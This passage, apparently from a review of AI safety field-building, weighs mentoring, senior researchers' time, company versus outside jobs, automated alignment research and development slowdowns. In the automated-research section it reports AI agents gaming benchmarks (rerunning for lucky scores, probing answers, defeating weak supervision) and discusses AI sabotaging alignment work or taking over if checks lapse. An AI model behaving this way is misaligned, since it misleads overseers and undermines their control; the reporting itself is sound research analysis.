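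In this example, halving the mentor's weekly effort saves only two months, because the juniors add nothing until their training year is over, while halving the length of the training saves eight months. Someone who expects powerful AI soon should therefore prioritize making juniors useful quickly over saving the mentor's time. Juniors who add little can still be worth the effort if they soon work alone, but if they also need constant supervision, the mentor would do better without them. This supports the employers' preference for people who can work independently.

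In the original example, a mentor who starts in December 2026 would break even in April 2028. According to the AI Futures Project's November forecast, AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive before then, unless development slows. Mentoring can still be worthwhile because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. Suppose there is a 60% chance that human research stops mattering after one year and a 40% chance that it matters for five. Mentoring loses 0.3 units in the one-year case and gains 3.3 in the five-year case, for an average gain of about 1.1.

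The mentor's own work is the better choice only if a unit of research is worth more than seven times as much in the one-year case as in the five-year case. That may be true for someone whose results a leading company will use immediately, but most researchers would struggle to meet that standard. The choice of junior matters at least as much as the forecast. With the single weaker junior, mentoring gains only 0.1 units in the five-year case and loses an average of 0.14 overall, so the mentor should decline.

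The model leaves out several benefits. Juniors usually do some research while they train, and if each of the three produced 0.1 units in the first year, together they would make up for the research the mentor gave up. Mentors also learn which juniors are good, which is the information employers most want. If a bad hire would take up 30% of a supervisor's time for six months, a frank reference that prevents one saves 0.15 units, half of what the mentor gave up.

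Juniors can also become mentors. The original example gains 2.4 units over four years. If one of the three juniors spends the third year training three more people on the same terms, the gain rises to about 3.2. This estimate is optimistic, since someone with a year's experience probably can't teach as well as the original mentor. Over a two-year period, the extra training adds nothing because it doesn't start until the third year.

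Other omissions make mentoring look better than it is. A mentor may lose much more than 30% of their output if meetings interrupt their work every day. Some juniors would have found another mentor anyway, and some will leave the field. If only one of the three stays, mentoring breaks even after 24 months instead of 16. The units are also misleading when a senior person is working on something nobody else can do, because no number of routine experiments can replace a new idea that the others need.

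### Other claims on the same hours

That last point is the best reason for senior people to protect time for their own research. The slow lines of work Soares describes, which take years of one person's thought no matter how many people help, would suffer badly if that person spent every other day in meetings. This reason is much weaker for a researcher whose experiments a capable colleague could run just as well.

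Managing a team may achieve more than either research or mentoring. In reply to a reader, a contributor to the 2024 MATS study estimated that one manager allows for five to ten more Iterators and deserves credit for about half their output, which would make the manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees. Many interviewees wanted a similar ratio, such as 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

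The estimate assumes that the organisation couldn't have hired those people otherwise, and that it can find them once the manager arrives. But at least one important employer had a similar view. Anthropic's interpretability team called managers its most important vacancy in its April 2024 update, as a team member noted in the same discussion. The job was hard to fill because the team wanted someone with research or engineering experience who also liked managing people and believed in its research.

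There is less evidence of a shortage of people to lead organisations. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found only anecdotes of groups that had searched a long time for a leader. Such a shortage is easy to miss because, when a director leaves, a researcher may fill the vacancy out of duty. The review suggests that rewards may be part of the problem. In most businesses, leaders get more pay and status than their staff, but a successful AI safety researcher may get as much of both as a leader, with far less risk.

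Founders have trouble earning the credibility that funders want. Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that founders need references from leading researchers and some credible work to get their first few months of funding. A senior researcher could therefore help a capable manager start an organisation by advising for a few months and vouching for the plan, then go back to research. That would take much less time than running the organisation.

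Judging grants takes few people but affects a lot of work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports an estimate by Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants. Together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If the total were $300 million, each would be responsible for $5 million to $10 million on average. Improving the results of one person's share by 10% would be worth an extra $500,000 to $1 million in grants, enough to employ several researchers.

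Hazell says grantmaking teams are so stretched that they often leave promising opportunities unfunded. The teams have been growing fast from a small base. Longview Philanthropy went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team tripled. They may soon need many more grantmakers, because Anthropic employees and investors could have far more to give away after the company goes public. Well over half of philanthropic money for AI safety probably comes from Coefficient Giving, so projects it can't support have few other sources of funding.

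It's less clear that grantmakers need to be senior. Careers advisers often say the job suits people who already know a field well, but Hazell took it straight after graduate school. Another grantmaker who started young, interviewed for the same review, defended hiring beginners, arguing that experienced people usually give up too much valuable work to take the job. Critics, however, worry that the people who judge policy grants have little hands-on experience of advocacy.

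A sensible compromise is for less experienced staff to run the process and ask senior researchers about the hardest technical questions. MATS does something like this to choose its mentors. Kidd deliberately built the selection committee from the experts whom Coefficient Giving consulted or would have consulted. This saves the funder work, but the same small group then influences both who gets money and who trains the next researchers, so any blind spot its members share will spread to much of the field.

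Officials also need expert advice, but senior researchers may be worse at giving it than they expect. Employers told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how governments make policy. They learn much of this only by working with people in government. A researcher who can spare a day a month would probably do best to work with someone who knows the relevant institution and can say which question an official has to answer that month.

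Senior people can combine one large commitment with a few short tasks that need their judgement. Leading an organisation or pursuing a difficult idea takes most of a person's week, but reviewing a grant, writing a reference or checking a briefing can take just an afternoon, and sometimes only a specialist can do these tasks well. Someone who tries to run an organisation, mentor six people and do original research will probably do all three badly.

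### Making senior time go further

Research managers can take over part of supervision. They needn't be outstanding researchers, so more people could do the job. At MATS they support fellows' projects, help with career plans and introduce fellows to people in the field. If a manager reduced a mentor's share from 30% of the year to 10%, the mentor could take nine juniors instead of three in the same total time. But nine projects need more of the mentor's research taste than three do, and the manager can't supply it.

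It's uncertain how easily organisations can find such managers. In 2024, yams and colleagues thought people with management skills were plentiful outside AI safety, and that organisations often succeeded in hiring people with little experience of the field. Kairos and Constellation, which both run programmes for people entering AI safety, were much more pessimistic in spring 2026. They said research jobs attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other jobs often attract five or fewer people who meet the core requirements.

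Those requirements explain much of the difference. Kairos and Constellation say that accountants and lawyers can come from anywhere, but that programme managers and chiefs of staff need to know the field and care about its aims. Employers decide how strictly to apply these requirements, so they may be causing part of the shortage. A reader of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* pointed out that environmental and labour movements have trained organisers for decades. Hiring one of these organisers and spending two months explaining AI safety to them could be better than leaving a post empty for a year.

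Kairos and Constellation based their figures on their own hiring and on conversations with about 30 leaders. They published them while announcing a programme to fix the problem, the Generator Residency, for which they planned to take 15 to 30 people in the summer of 2026. They counted about seven existing fellowships for people who don't do research, with around 300 places a year, far fewer than research fellowships offer. They also say that worry about short timelines pushes people away from these careers. If they are right, the crunch-time argument has worsened the shortage of senior time, because people who could have run organisations went into research instead.

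Good operations staff can save senior time within months. Suppose a director spends 40% of the week on contracts, recruitment and budgets, and a new operations manager takes on half of that work. If the handover takes 10% of the director's week for three months, the director recovers that time after four and a half months, including the handover, compared with 16 months for mentoring in the earlier example. This calculation leaves out the time spent finding the manager, which could be long if few applicants are suitable.

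Employers gave MATS seemingly conflicting suggestions about how long trials should be. Some wanted longer trials, because a three-month fellowship often can't show whether someone is independent or just works well under close supervision. Others suggested four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. Short trials make sense for finding out whether someone fits a particular team, but they can't show whether someone is independent if three months isn't long enough.

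Trials are meant to save senior researchers' time, but they also take it up. If a senior researcher spends three hours a week on each candidate, 20 four-week trials take 240 hours, or six working weeks. That is worthwhile if it prevents a couple of bad hires, but wasteful for candidates whom someone else could have ruled out with a coding test. A research manager could run most of the trial and ask the senior researcher to judge only the final results.

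Structured references would take much less of senior people's time. Employers suggested that every fellow leave with an assessment from their mentor covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. They trust assessments from known AI safety researchers, but find ordinary academic references nearly useless because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Mentors who want their fellows to get jobs could easily exaggerate too. Asking them to compare each fellow with earlier ones, and later checking their judgements against how the fellows did, would make this harder. References only help people who have already found a respected mentor, so they should supplement open applications.

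Other suggestions would train people to need less supervision. Fellows could work on large shared codebases like those inside AI companies. Those interested in governance could work in a congressional office or an agency instead of writing a policy paper alone. Both would give fellows experience that employers now have to provide, though someone experienced would still have to run the codebase or host the fellow.

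Recruiting senior people from other fields is the most direct remedy, but it works better for some jobs than others. Yams and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to hire Connectors from outside, because people learn to think well about AI safety mainly by thinking about it for a long time. Even Iterators might need six months or more to catch up. An experienced laboratory manager could help much sooner by running projects and teaching juniors to plan experiments, as long as someone who knows alignment sets the direction. The alignment expert would have less supervising to do, but would still have to teach the newcomer at first.

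### Inside the companies or outside them

Where senior people work may matter as much as how they spend their week. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then became chief scientist of the AI Security Institute. In June 2026 he told the podcast host Tom Reed that many safety researchers at AI companies should move to governments or non-profits. His main reason is that the companies already have many safety researchers, so each additional one adds less. He thinks people miss this because they see their own research agenda as irreplaceable, although the company would probably continue much of it after they left.

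Irving found that a government post offered things he couldn't get at a company, including contact with national security experts and a part in making policy. Governments also listened more readily to another government. Foreign officials paid more attention to findings from METR or Apollo Research when the institute presented them alongside its own than when those groups approached the officials alone.

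The available headcounts only partly support his claim about diminishing returns. McAleese estimates that in 2025 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had 85 technical safety staff between them, and the institute had 50. By that count the institute already had more than any one of the companies, so the case for moving is stronger for governments that have hardly any such staff. But returns don't depend only on headcount, and a government adviser may be useful across many more subjects than a researcher on a company team.

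Irving says it would probably be bad if every safety researcher left the companies. Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, makes a broader appeal in the open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argues that safety work at the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with getting the next model ready to ship. He concedes that staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. He proposes independent work instead, such as that of LawZero, his non-profit in Montreal, which aims to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

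Irving's argument gets weaker with each person who leaves, but Bengio's applies to everyone who puts safety first. If all of those people followed Bengio's advice, the companies would have fewer people inside who might object to a risky decision. How much that matters depends on whether those people are changing decisions now.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, thinks people worried about AI risk can do good by working at AI companies. He argues in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, that a leading company can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. It can also try out rules that governments might later impose, and learn before anyone else what advanced AI can do. He expects that if everyone who shares his concerns avoided AI companies, progress would slow only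 slightly, because plenty of others want to win the race and would take the investment. He also thinks outside groups can do as much good as people at companies.

None of these men is neutral. Irving has since co-founded Resolution, a non-profit that is hiring alignment researchers, and Bengio is recruiting for LawZero. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial stake in the company. Their arguments may still be right, but these interests are a reason to look at what other people with inside experience have concluded.

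Several senior people have left Anthropic. Joe Benton worked on its safety team until August 2026 and then joined METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that governments are unlikely to restrain AI development while only the companies can see how fast it is moving. Shaya Zarkesh, who led Anthropic's research infrastructure team, criticises the company's strategy more directly. In an open letter of 1 December, Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's belief that only it will take proper care has sped up the race and made cooperation harder (described in Faisal, 2026, *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance*).

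Others have stayed and criticised the industry from inside. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, two of its senior safety staff publicly supported parts of Coxon's warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, said that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, and Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are more worried. Their statements carried extra weight because they still worked there. The statements also suggest that worried people in senior posts haven't been enough to make the company safe, though nobody knows what it would have done without them.

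Where a person should work depends a lot on the job they would be leaving. Employers told MATS that putting safety methods into a company's products requires reducing harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and that only people inside the companies can study this. People who do that work, or who can delay a release, have a strong reason to stay. Someone who mostly experiments on models that anyone can download gives up much less by leaving, and may be freer to publish elsewhere.

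Outside groups also depend on people inside AI companies. METR's assessment of Anthropic, for example, relied on access that the company could have refused. Employees who press for wider access make outside evaluators more useful. If they all left to join the evaluators, the evaluators would gain staff but have fewer people inside the companies arguing for access.

Changing jobs also takes time, which matters more as timelines shorten. Some government posts require citizenship or a security clearance, and newcomers then have to learn how the institution works. If a move uses up six months and powerful AI is 18 months away, the new job must be at least 1.5 times as valuable as the old one to be worth switching to. If powerful AI is five years away, the new job needs to be only about 11% more valuable. A company researcher who expects powerful AI very soon could instead keep their job and seek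 permission to spend a few months advising officials or working with an outside evaluator.

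## Will AI systems do the alignment research instead?

In 2026, AI systems outperformed experienced researchers on alignment problems whose results a computer can score. If AI systems can soon do most alignment research, preparing to use them may matter more than training newcomers. So someone can agree that powerful AI is close and alignment is unsolved, and still reject a recruitment drive.

### Redirecting AI labour

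Cotra made the fullest case for this in her interview with 80,000 Hours. Once AI systems can automate research, she wants people to use them to align and control the next generation, which would then do the same for the one after. People have often used a technology to handle the problems it created, as when police use cars to respond to drive-by shootings. She would also use AI to patch security flaws before attackers find them, to develop medical defences against new diseases and to look for agreements that rival governments could accept.

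By her account, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have published safety plans in which AI does more of the safety work as it improves.

The plan works only if the crunch-time window lasts at least six to twelve months and people notice when it opens. If it closed within days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect anything.

To help with alignment research, AI also has to be good at more than making better AI. Cotra describes an unlucky case in which AI systems are brilliant at making new models learn more efficiently but useless for anything else. A company could then know for six months that it was crunch time but get no help from these systems, until one of them found a method that led to superintelligence. She thinks AI will be less useful the further a task is from machine learning and coding, so it may lag in policy design and moral philosophy. But much safety research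 is close to ordinary machine learning, and the people she knows who get big speed-ups from AI are safety researchers. Developers could also use AI's research ability to train it in the skills it lacks.

Funders would have to change too. When Cotra spoke in October 2025, more than 80% of her employer's grant money went to salaries. She thought that within a few years most of it might go to AI model access or rented chips. By then, the leading company might keep its best models to itself or charge a very high price for them. Cotra expected competition to keep the best models on sale at least when the window opens. A funder could prepare by buying chips and renting them out until it needs them, or by holding shares that rise with the price of computing power.

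### Superalignment and its successors

OpenAI adopted this approach in July 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike both left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had prioritized products over safety.

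Leike went to Anthropic and kept working on the idea. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study Leike co-wrote, gave AI agents a problem that the OpenAI team had worked on. Weak-to-strong supervision means training a capable model using only a less capable model's judgements, much as people will have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. In the main test, a weak model judged which of two chatbot answers was better, and the agents had to find a way to train a stronger model from those unreliable judgements. The measure was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

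(trained model's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a method that reaches 70% recovers half the gap, or 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days and a combined 800 hours of work. People chose the problem, built the test and gave each agent a different, loosely worded research direction, but didn't tell the agents how to proceed. Agents without separate directions soon settled on the same few ideas and made slower progress.

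The agents cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. If both people worked eight hours a day, they worked 112 hours in total, which would cost about $17,000 at $150 an hour, the rate human researchers earned in a later Anthropic study. The agents therefore got much further for about the same money.

The 0.97 is probably too high, because agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and so had many chances to fit that particular test. Some trained the same model repeatedly with different random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find out which answer was right. On a separate set of coding problems, agents ran the code to check whether it worked, which defeated the purpose of learning from a weak model. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They also tried one of the agents' best methods on a Claude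 model with Anthropic's own training system, but the score improved by only half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, published by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in August, tested AI agents on faults that developers already try to fix. Teams of five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. People chose and checked the benchmarks. For up to 48 hours, the agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip and saw its score. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

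For comparison, 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking about six hours on average. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

They found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods the agents tried, and most of it consisted of rerunning a method in the hope of a luckier score. A bigger worry is that the models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them. Any one of these drops might be due to chance, but a drop in all ten cases probably isn't. The check for lost abilities could miss a drop of up to 11 to 13 points.

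Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model can align a stronger one, which is the step Cotra's plan depends on most. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model, which had gone through all of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet's best dataset had only about 2,400 examples, while published methods have used 300,000 or more. The comparison somewhat overstates Sonnet's success, because the early version had already had some alignment training and Sonnet was trying to raise the score on that same audit.

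Anthropic staff and fellows ran both studies, and the company's safety plans depend partly on this kind of research succeeding. But both reports describe their failures in detail, and Wen and colleagues released their code so that others can repeat the work.

### Trusting and checking the work

A misaligned AI system might do alignment research badly on purpose, because good research could expose it or help people control it. Wiblin suggested in the interview that this makes alignment the worst job to give an AI that nobody trusts. Cotra replied that a system hoping to take over would have just as much reason to sabotage defences against bioweapons or tools that help people think more clearly. Developers are working on ways to get useful work out of systems they don't trust by limiting what the systems can do and checking what they produce. Cotra is fairly optimistic that this will work for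 early systems that aren't vastly smarter than people.

The 2026 experiments are weak evidence about sabotage. Agents that cheated were trying to score higher, whereas a saboteur would hold back or hide a flaw in its work. Developers might notice a system holding back on a benchmark, because weaker systems would outscore it, but this would be much harder to notice on a problem with no benchmark.

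Many important alignment problems are like that. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated research can be dangerous where people have to judge the results, because people can miss errors. One such problem is finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal. New models may also have faults that nobody has written a test for. Some faults may appear only after days of work, so each attempt to fix them would be slow.

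Wen and colleagues think designing evaluations is becoming the hardest part of alignment research, in place of coming up with ideas and testing them. AI isn't yet much help with designing evaluations, judging by the useless ones that models produced for METR in November.

Checking also limits how much AI can speed up research. If a project would take a researcher 20 hours and checking an AI's version takes two, the researcher can get through ten times as many projects. If checking takes ten hours, the researcher can get through only twice as many, however many agents are running. Wen and colleagues verified the agents' methods in far less time than they would have needed to invent them, but they expect the methods to become harder to follow if developers reward agents only for results. Researchers could stop checking to save time, but Cotra points out that this would give AI systems the power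 to take over.

Even if AI systems do good alignment research, it may not be enough in the time available. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research.

### What the companies have promised

Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies won't redirect much AI labour to safety. She imagines a company with AI systems equivalent to 100,000 very capable people and only 100 of them working on safety. Wiblin noted when introducing the interview that no major AI company had given a figure for how much it would redirect.

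That still seems true in December 2026. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), published on 19 November, calls on companies to promise a quarter of their computing power to safety. The promise would take effect only shortly before AI could do nearly all white-collar work, a point the AI Futures Project's model puts at about 210 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). ptd admits that this is too little, but hopes it would set a precedent. On 1 December, Lifland still described the companies' plans for AI-assisted safety research as "nebulous".

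Companies have taken smaller steps. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how they divide their computing power. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research computing power in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic has since moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report relayed in AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026).

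Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for capabilities research. This restricts one use of the model but doesn't commit it to any safety work. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing needs (Constantin, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, August 2026). That extra computing is for monitoring models rather than finding out how to align them.

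In Cotra's example, a company that kept 6% of its AI labour on safety would have the equivalent of 6,000 people working on it. McAleese counted about 600 people in the whole technical field in 2025, so keeping even today's share would be far better than the outcome Cotra fears. The next table shows what a company could gain by moving more computing power from capabilities research to safety. It assumes that AI does all the research, that AI labour is proportional to computing power, and that λ, the exponent on research labour, is 0.5 for both kinds of work.

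| Safety share, up from 6% | Safety progress | Capabilities progress | Capabilities progress lost in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.4 times as fast | 3% slower | Under 2 weeks |
| 25% | 2 times as fast | 11% slower | Under 6 weeks |
| 50% | 2.9 times as fast | 27% slower | 14 weeks |

Doubling the pace of safety research for under six weeks of lost progress looks like a good trade for society, but a company in a race may see it differently. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Companies would accept the trade more readily if they all made it together, but Cotra expects antitrust law to be an obstacle to such an agreement.

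A company could instead take the computing power from its customers, which wouldn't slow its capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking it from customers with taking it from capabilities research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving computing power from customers to safety early on lowers it to 51%. Of the rules Gan tested that also cut capabilities research, the best lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend on assumptions about how much safety research reduces the danger, which nobody can yet measure well, so they are better for comparing sources than for predicting the risk.

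Any commitment also has to define safety research. Cotra doubts that regulators have enough technical knowledge to judge what each team in a company is really working on. Westover and Sheffield's *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (2026) would count doubtful cases as capabilities work, so that companies couldn't escape a limit by relabelling what they do. Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) proposes that independent auditors verify companies' regular reports on how they use their computing power.

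OpenAI's promise to its Superalignment team is an example of weak wording. It covered a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023, but none of what it acquired later. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of today's amount is less than 1% of the total after three years.

### Which people the field would need

Employers told MATS in late 2025 that AI was helping experienced engineers most. Senior engineers notice when AI has designed code badly and tell it what to fix, while juniors often accept the code and build on it until somebody has to rewrite it. The employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They also expected to value research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems more.

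The August experiment suggests that when a computer can score the results, taste may matter less than employers think. Agents that started from an experienced researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Poor taste does little harm if an agent loses only half an hour on one chip to a bad idea. Researchers still need good taste when their experiments take a month each or their question has no clear measure of success.

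The agents also depended on what people had already discovered. For flattery, 98% of their methods used a technique from a 2023 paper. They closed 29% of the gap to a perfect score with a survey of earlier research and 21% without it, though Chen and colleagues ran this comparison only once. People who can find new approaches would therefore remain valuable even if AI did most of the testing.

These results partly support Cotra's advice to funders. At $150 an hour, a 2,000-hour working year costs $300,000, which would buy about 13,600 agent-hours at the April price. Those hours are worth little unless someone has designed a good test and is watching for cheating, so a funder would still have to pay some salaries.

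If AI takes over routine experiments, junior researchers lose the work that usually develops research taste. Each employer could save money by hiring fewer juniors, and the field could then run short of senior people a few years later. That shortage would be a serious problem if powerful AI is ten years away, but would hardly matter if it is two years away. But juniors might learn faster if agents can run in a day experiments that used to take a month, though this is only a guess. Someone who starts training now would do better to practise designing evaluations and finding mistakes in AI's research than to compete with AI at coding.

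### Work to start before the window

Cotra's general advice is to work now on whatever AI will be worst placed to do later. She wants medical stockpiles and public support for a treaty, and she would like governments to remove rules that slow their own use of AI. Otherwise, she says, companies will have fast cars while their regulators still have "horses and buggies".

Companies could raise the share of AI labour that goes to safety each year, so that they don't have to make a huge change within a few months. Large organisations are bad at sudden changes, and one that hasn't planned ahead could spend much of those months arguing about what to do.

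Funders have a similar problem. At Open Philanthropy, a junior staff member usually proposed a grant, and two to four layers of people then considered it. Cotra doubted that this process would work for a decision to spend a billion dollars on AI labour. A funder could decide in advance who may approve such a purchase and what evidence they would need. It could also regularly test whether AI can do its grantees' work.

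Good evaluations also take time to build. Chen and colleagues read about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark, and tests for faults that emerge over days of work will take longer to build. Researchers who build these tests now would give AI systems something useful to work on as soon as they can do alignment research.

Some theoretical work should start early too. Cotra points out that serial time will also limit AI systems, so finding the first of several necessary insights now saves time later. Routine experiments can wait unless someone needs the answer soon, because a six-month study that starts in December 2026 will finish in June 2027, when agents may be able to do the same work in a week.

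## Would slowing AI development help more than adding researchers?

When powerful AI is close, delaying it by a few months helps alignment research more than any realistic amount of hiring, because it gives everyone already in the field more time to work. But the slowdowns companies have tried so far have gained only days or weeks, and longer ones would probably need agreements between rival companies or governments.

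### Delay compared with hiring

Suppose the field has 1,000 researchers and powerful AI is a year away. A six-month delay would give them 500 more research-years and six more months for work that must be done in sequence. If recruits take six months to become productive, each would contribute half a year of research before the original deadline. The field would need 1,000 recruits immediately to get the same 500 research-years, and they would add no time for sequential work.

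More generally, if a field of *N* people has *T* years left and an onboarding lag of *L* years, the number of immediate recruits needed to match a delay of *D* years is

*ND* / (*T* − *L*)

Matching the six-month delay would take 200 recruits with three years left and about 53 with ten years left, so delay has its biggest advantage over hiring when timelines are short.

Delay has a larger advantage when we account for duplicated work. The delay adds 50% to the progress the field would make in its last year. To match that, recruits who become useful halfway through the year would have to double the field's pace for the remaining six months. That would take 3,000 recruits if λ, the exponent on the number of researchers, is 0.5, and 31,000 if it is 0.2.

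These figures assume the delay happens, but advocating for one may achieve nothing. If 100 researchers spend a year on advocacy, they give up 100 research-years. To make up for that, they would need to raise the chance of a six-month delay by 20 percentage points, or the chance of a ten-year delay by one point. Nobody knows whether 100 more advocates could do either.

A delay at one company also achieves little if others continue. If the leader stops for six months and its nearest rival is two months behind, powerful AI arrives at most two months later. According to a summary from Fudan University, Anthropic argued in mid-2026 that a pause by a single company would accomplish much less than one that leading companies in several countries joined and could verify.

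What companies do with the time also matters. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that companies should use the extra time to put in place serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing. A company that postpones one training run while its staff keep looking for better training methods delays powerful AI by much less than it delays that run.

### Why six weeks became two or three days

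Anthropic, for example, postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Amodei (2026) listed the delay among the steps Anthropic had already taken in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, where he also proposed laws to slow AI development. He wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

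Lifland estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought the true figure was slightly higher. The six-week delay affects one training run, and Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can still improve their algorithms and test them on smaller models, and the January run can use whatever they find. The company mostly loses six weeks of the new model's help with research. If that model would have made research 6% faster, for example, six weeks without it would delay progress by about two and a half days.

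Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses each new model for capabilities research could have a larger effect, because it repeats with every model. Lifland estimated that keeping it up throughout an intelligence explosion would postpone SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. Amodei proposed a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimated would postpone SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five. These estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

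Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

Limiting computing power would do more than adding researchers. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. Companies would use the rest for things like serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to negotiate a longer delay.

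The next table converts these estimates into research-years for a field of 1,000 researchers. It also shows how many people would have to be recruited immediately to provide the same number of research-years if powerful AI were a year away and onboarding took six months. The estimates are only roughly comparable because they concern slightly different milestones.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Research-years gained | Recruits needed to match |
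|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | 5–8 | 11–16 |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks | 38 | 77 |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months | About 170 | About 330 |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | 1 year | 1,000 | 2,000 |

On these figures, Anthropic may help alignment more by reassigning staff than by delaying pretraining. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company moved more than 100 people to safety-related work from teams that make its models more capable. If 50 of them do alignment research and need six months to become useful, they will contribute 25 research-years within a year, at least three times as much as the delay.

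Critics wanted a much longer wait than 14 days. Häggström (2026) calls it wholly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. If an intelligence explosion took six more model generations, as Häggström supposes it might, the waits would total only 84 days. Lifland also wants a longer wait but still sees some value in practising the technique. A company that has gone two weeks without its best model should find it easier to obey a law that requires three months.

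### Slowing down together

Leading companies seem willing to slow down if others do too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training after a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

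OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to train models with lower perplexity until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, thought this would help, but less than other methods. They pointed out that a developer could cheat with a model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable.

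If Chinese companies didn't slow down at all, American companies could together delay development only by the length of their lead before falling behind. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

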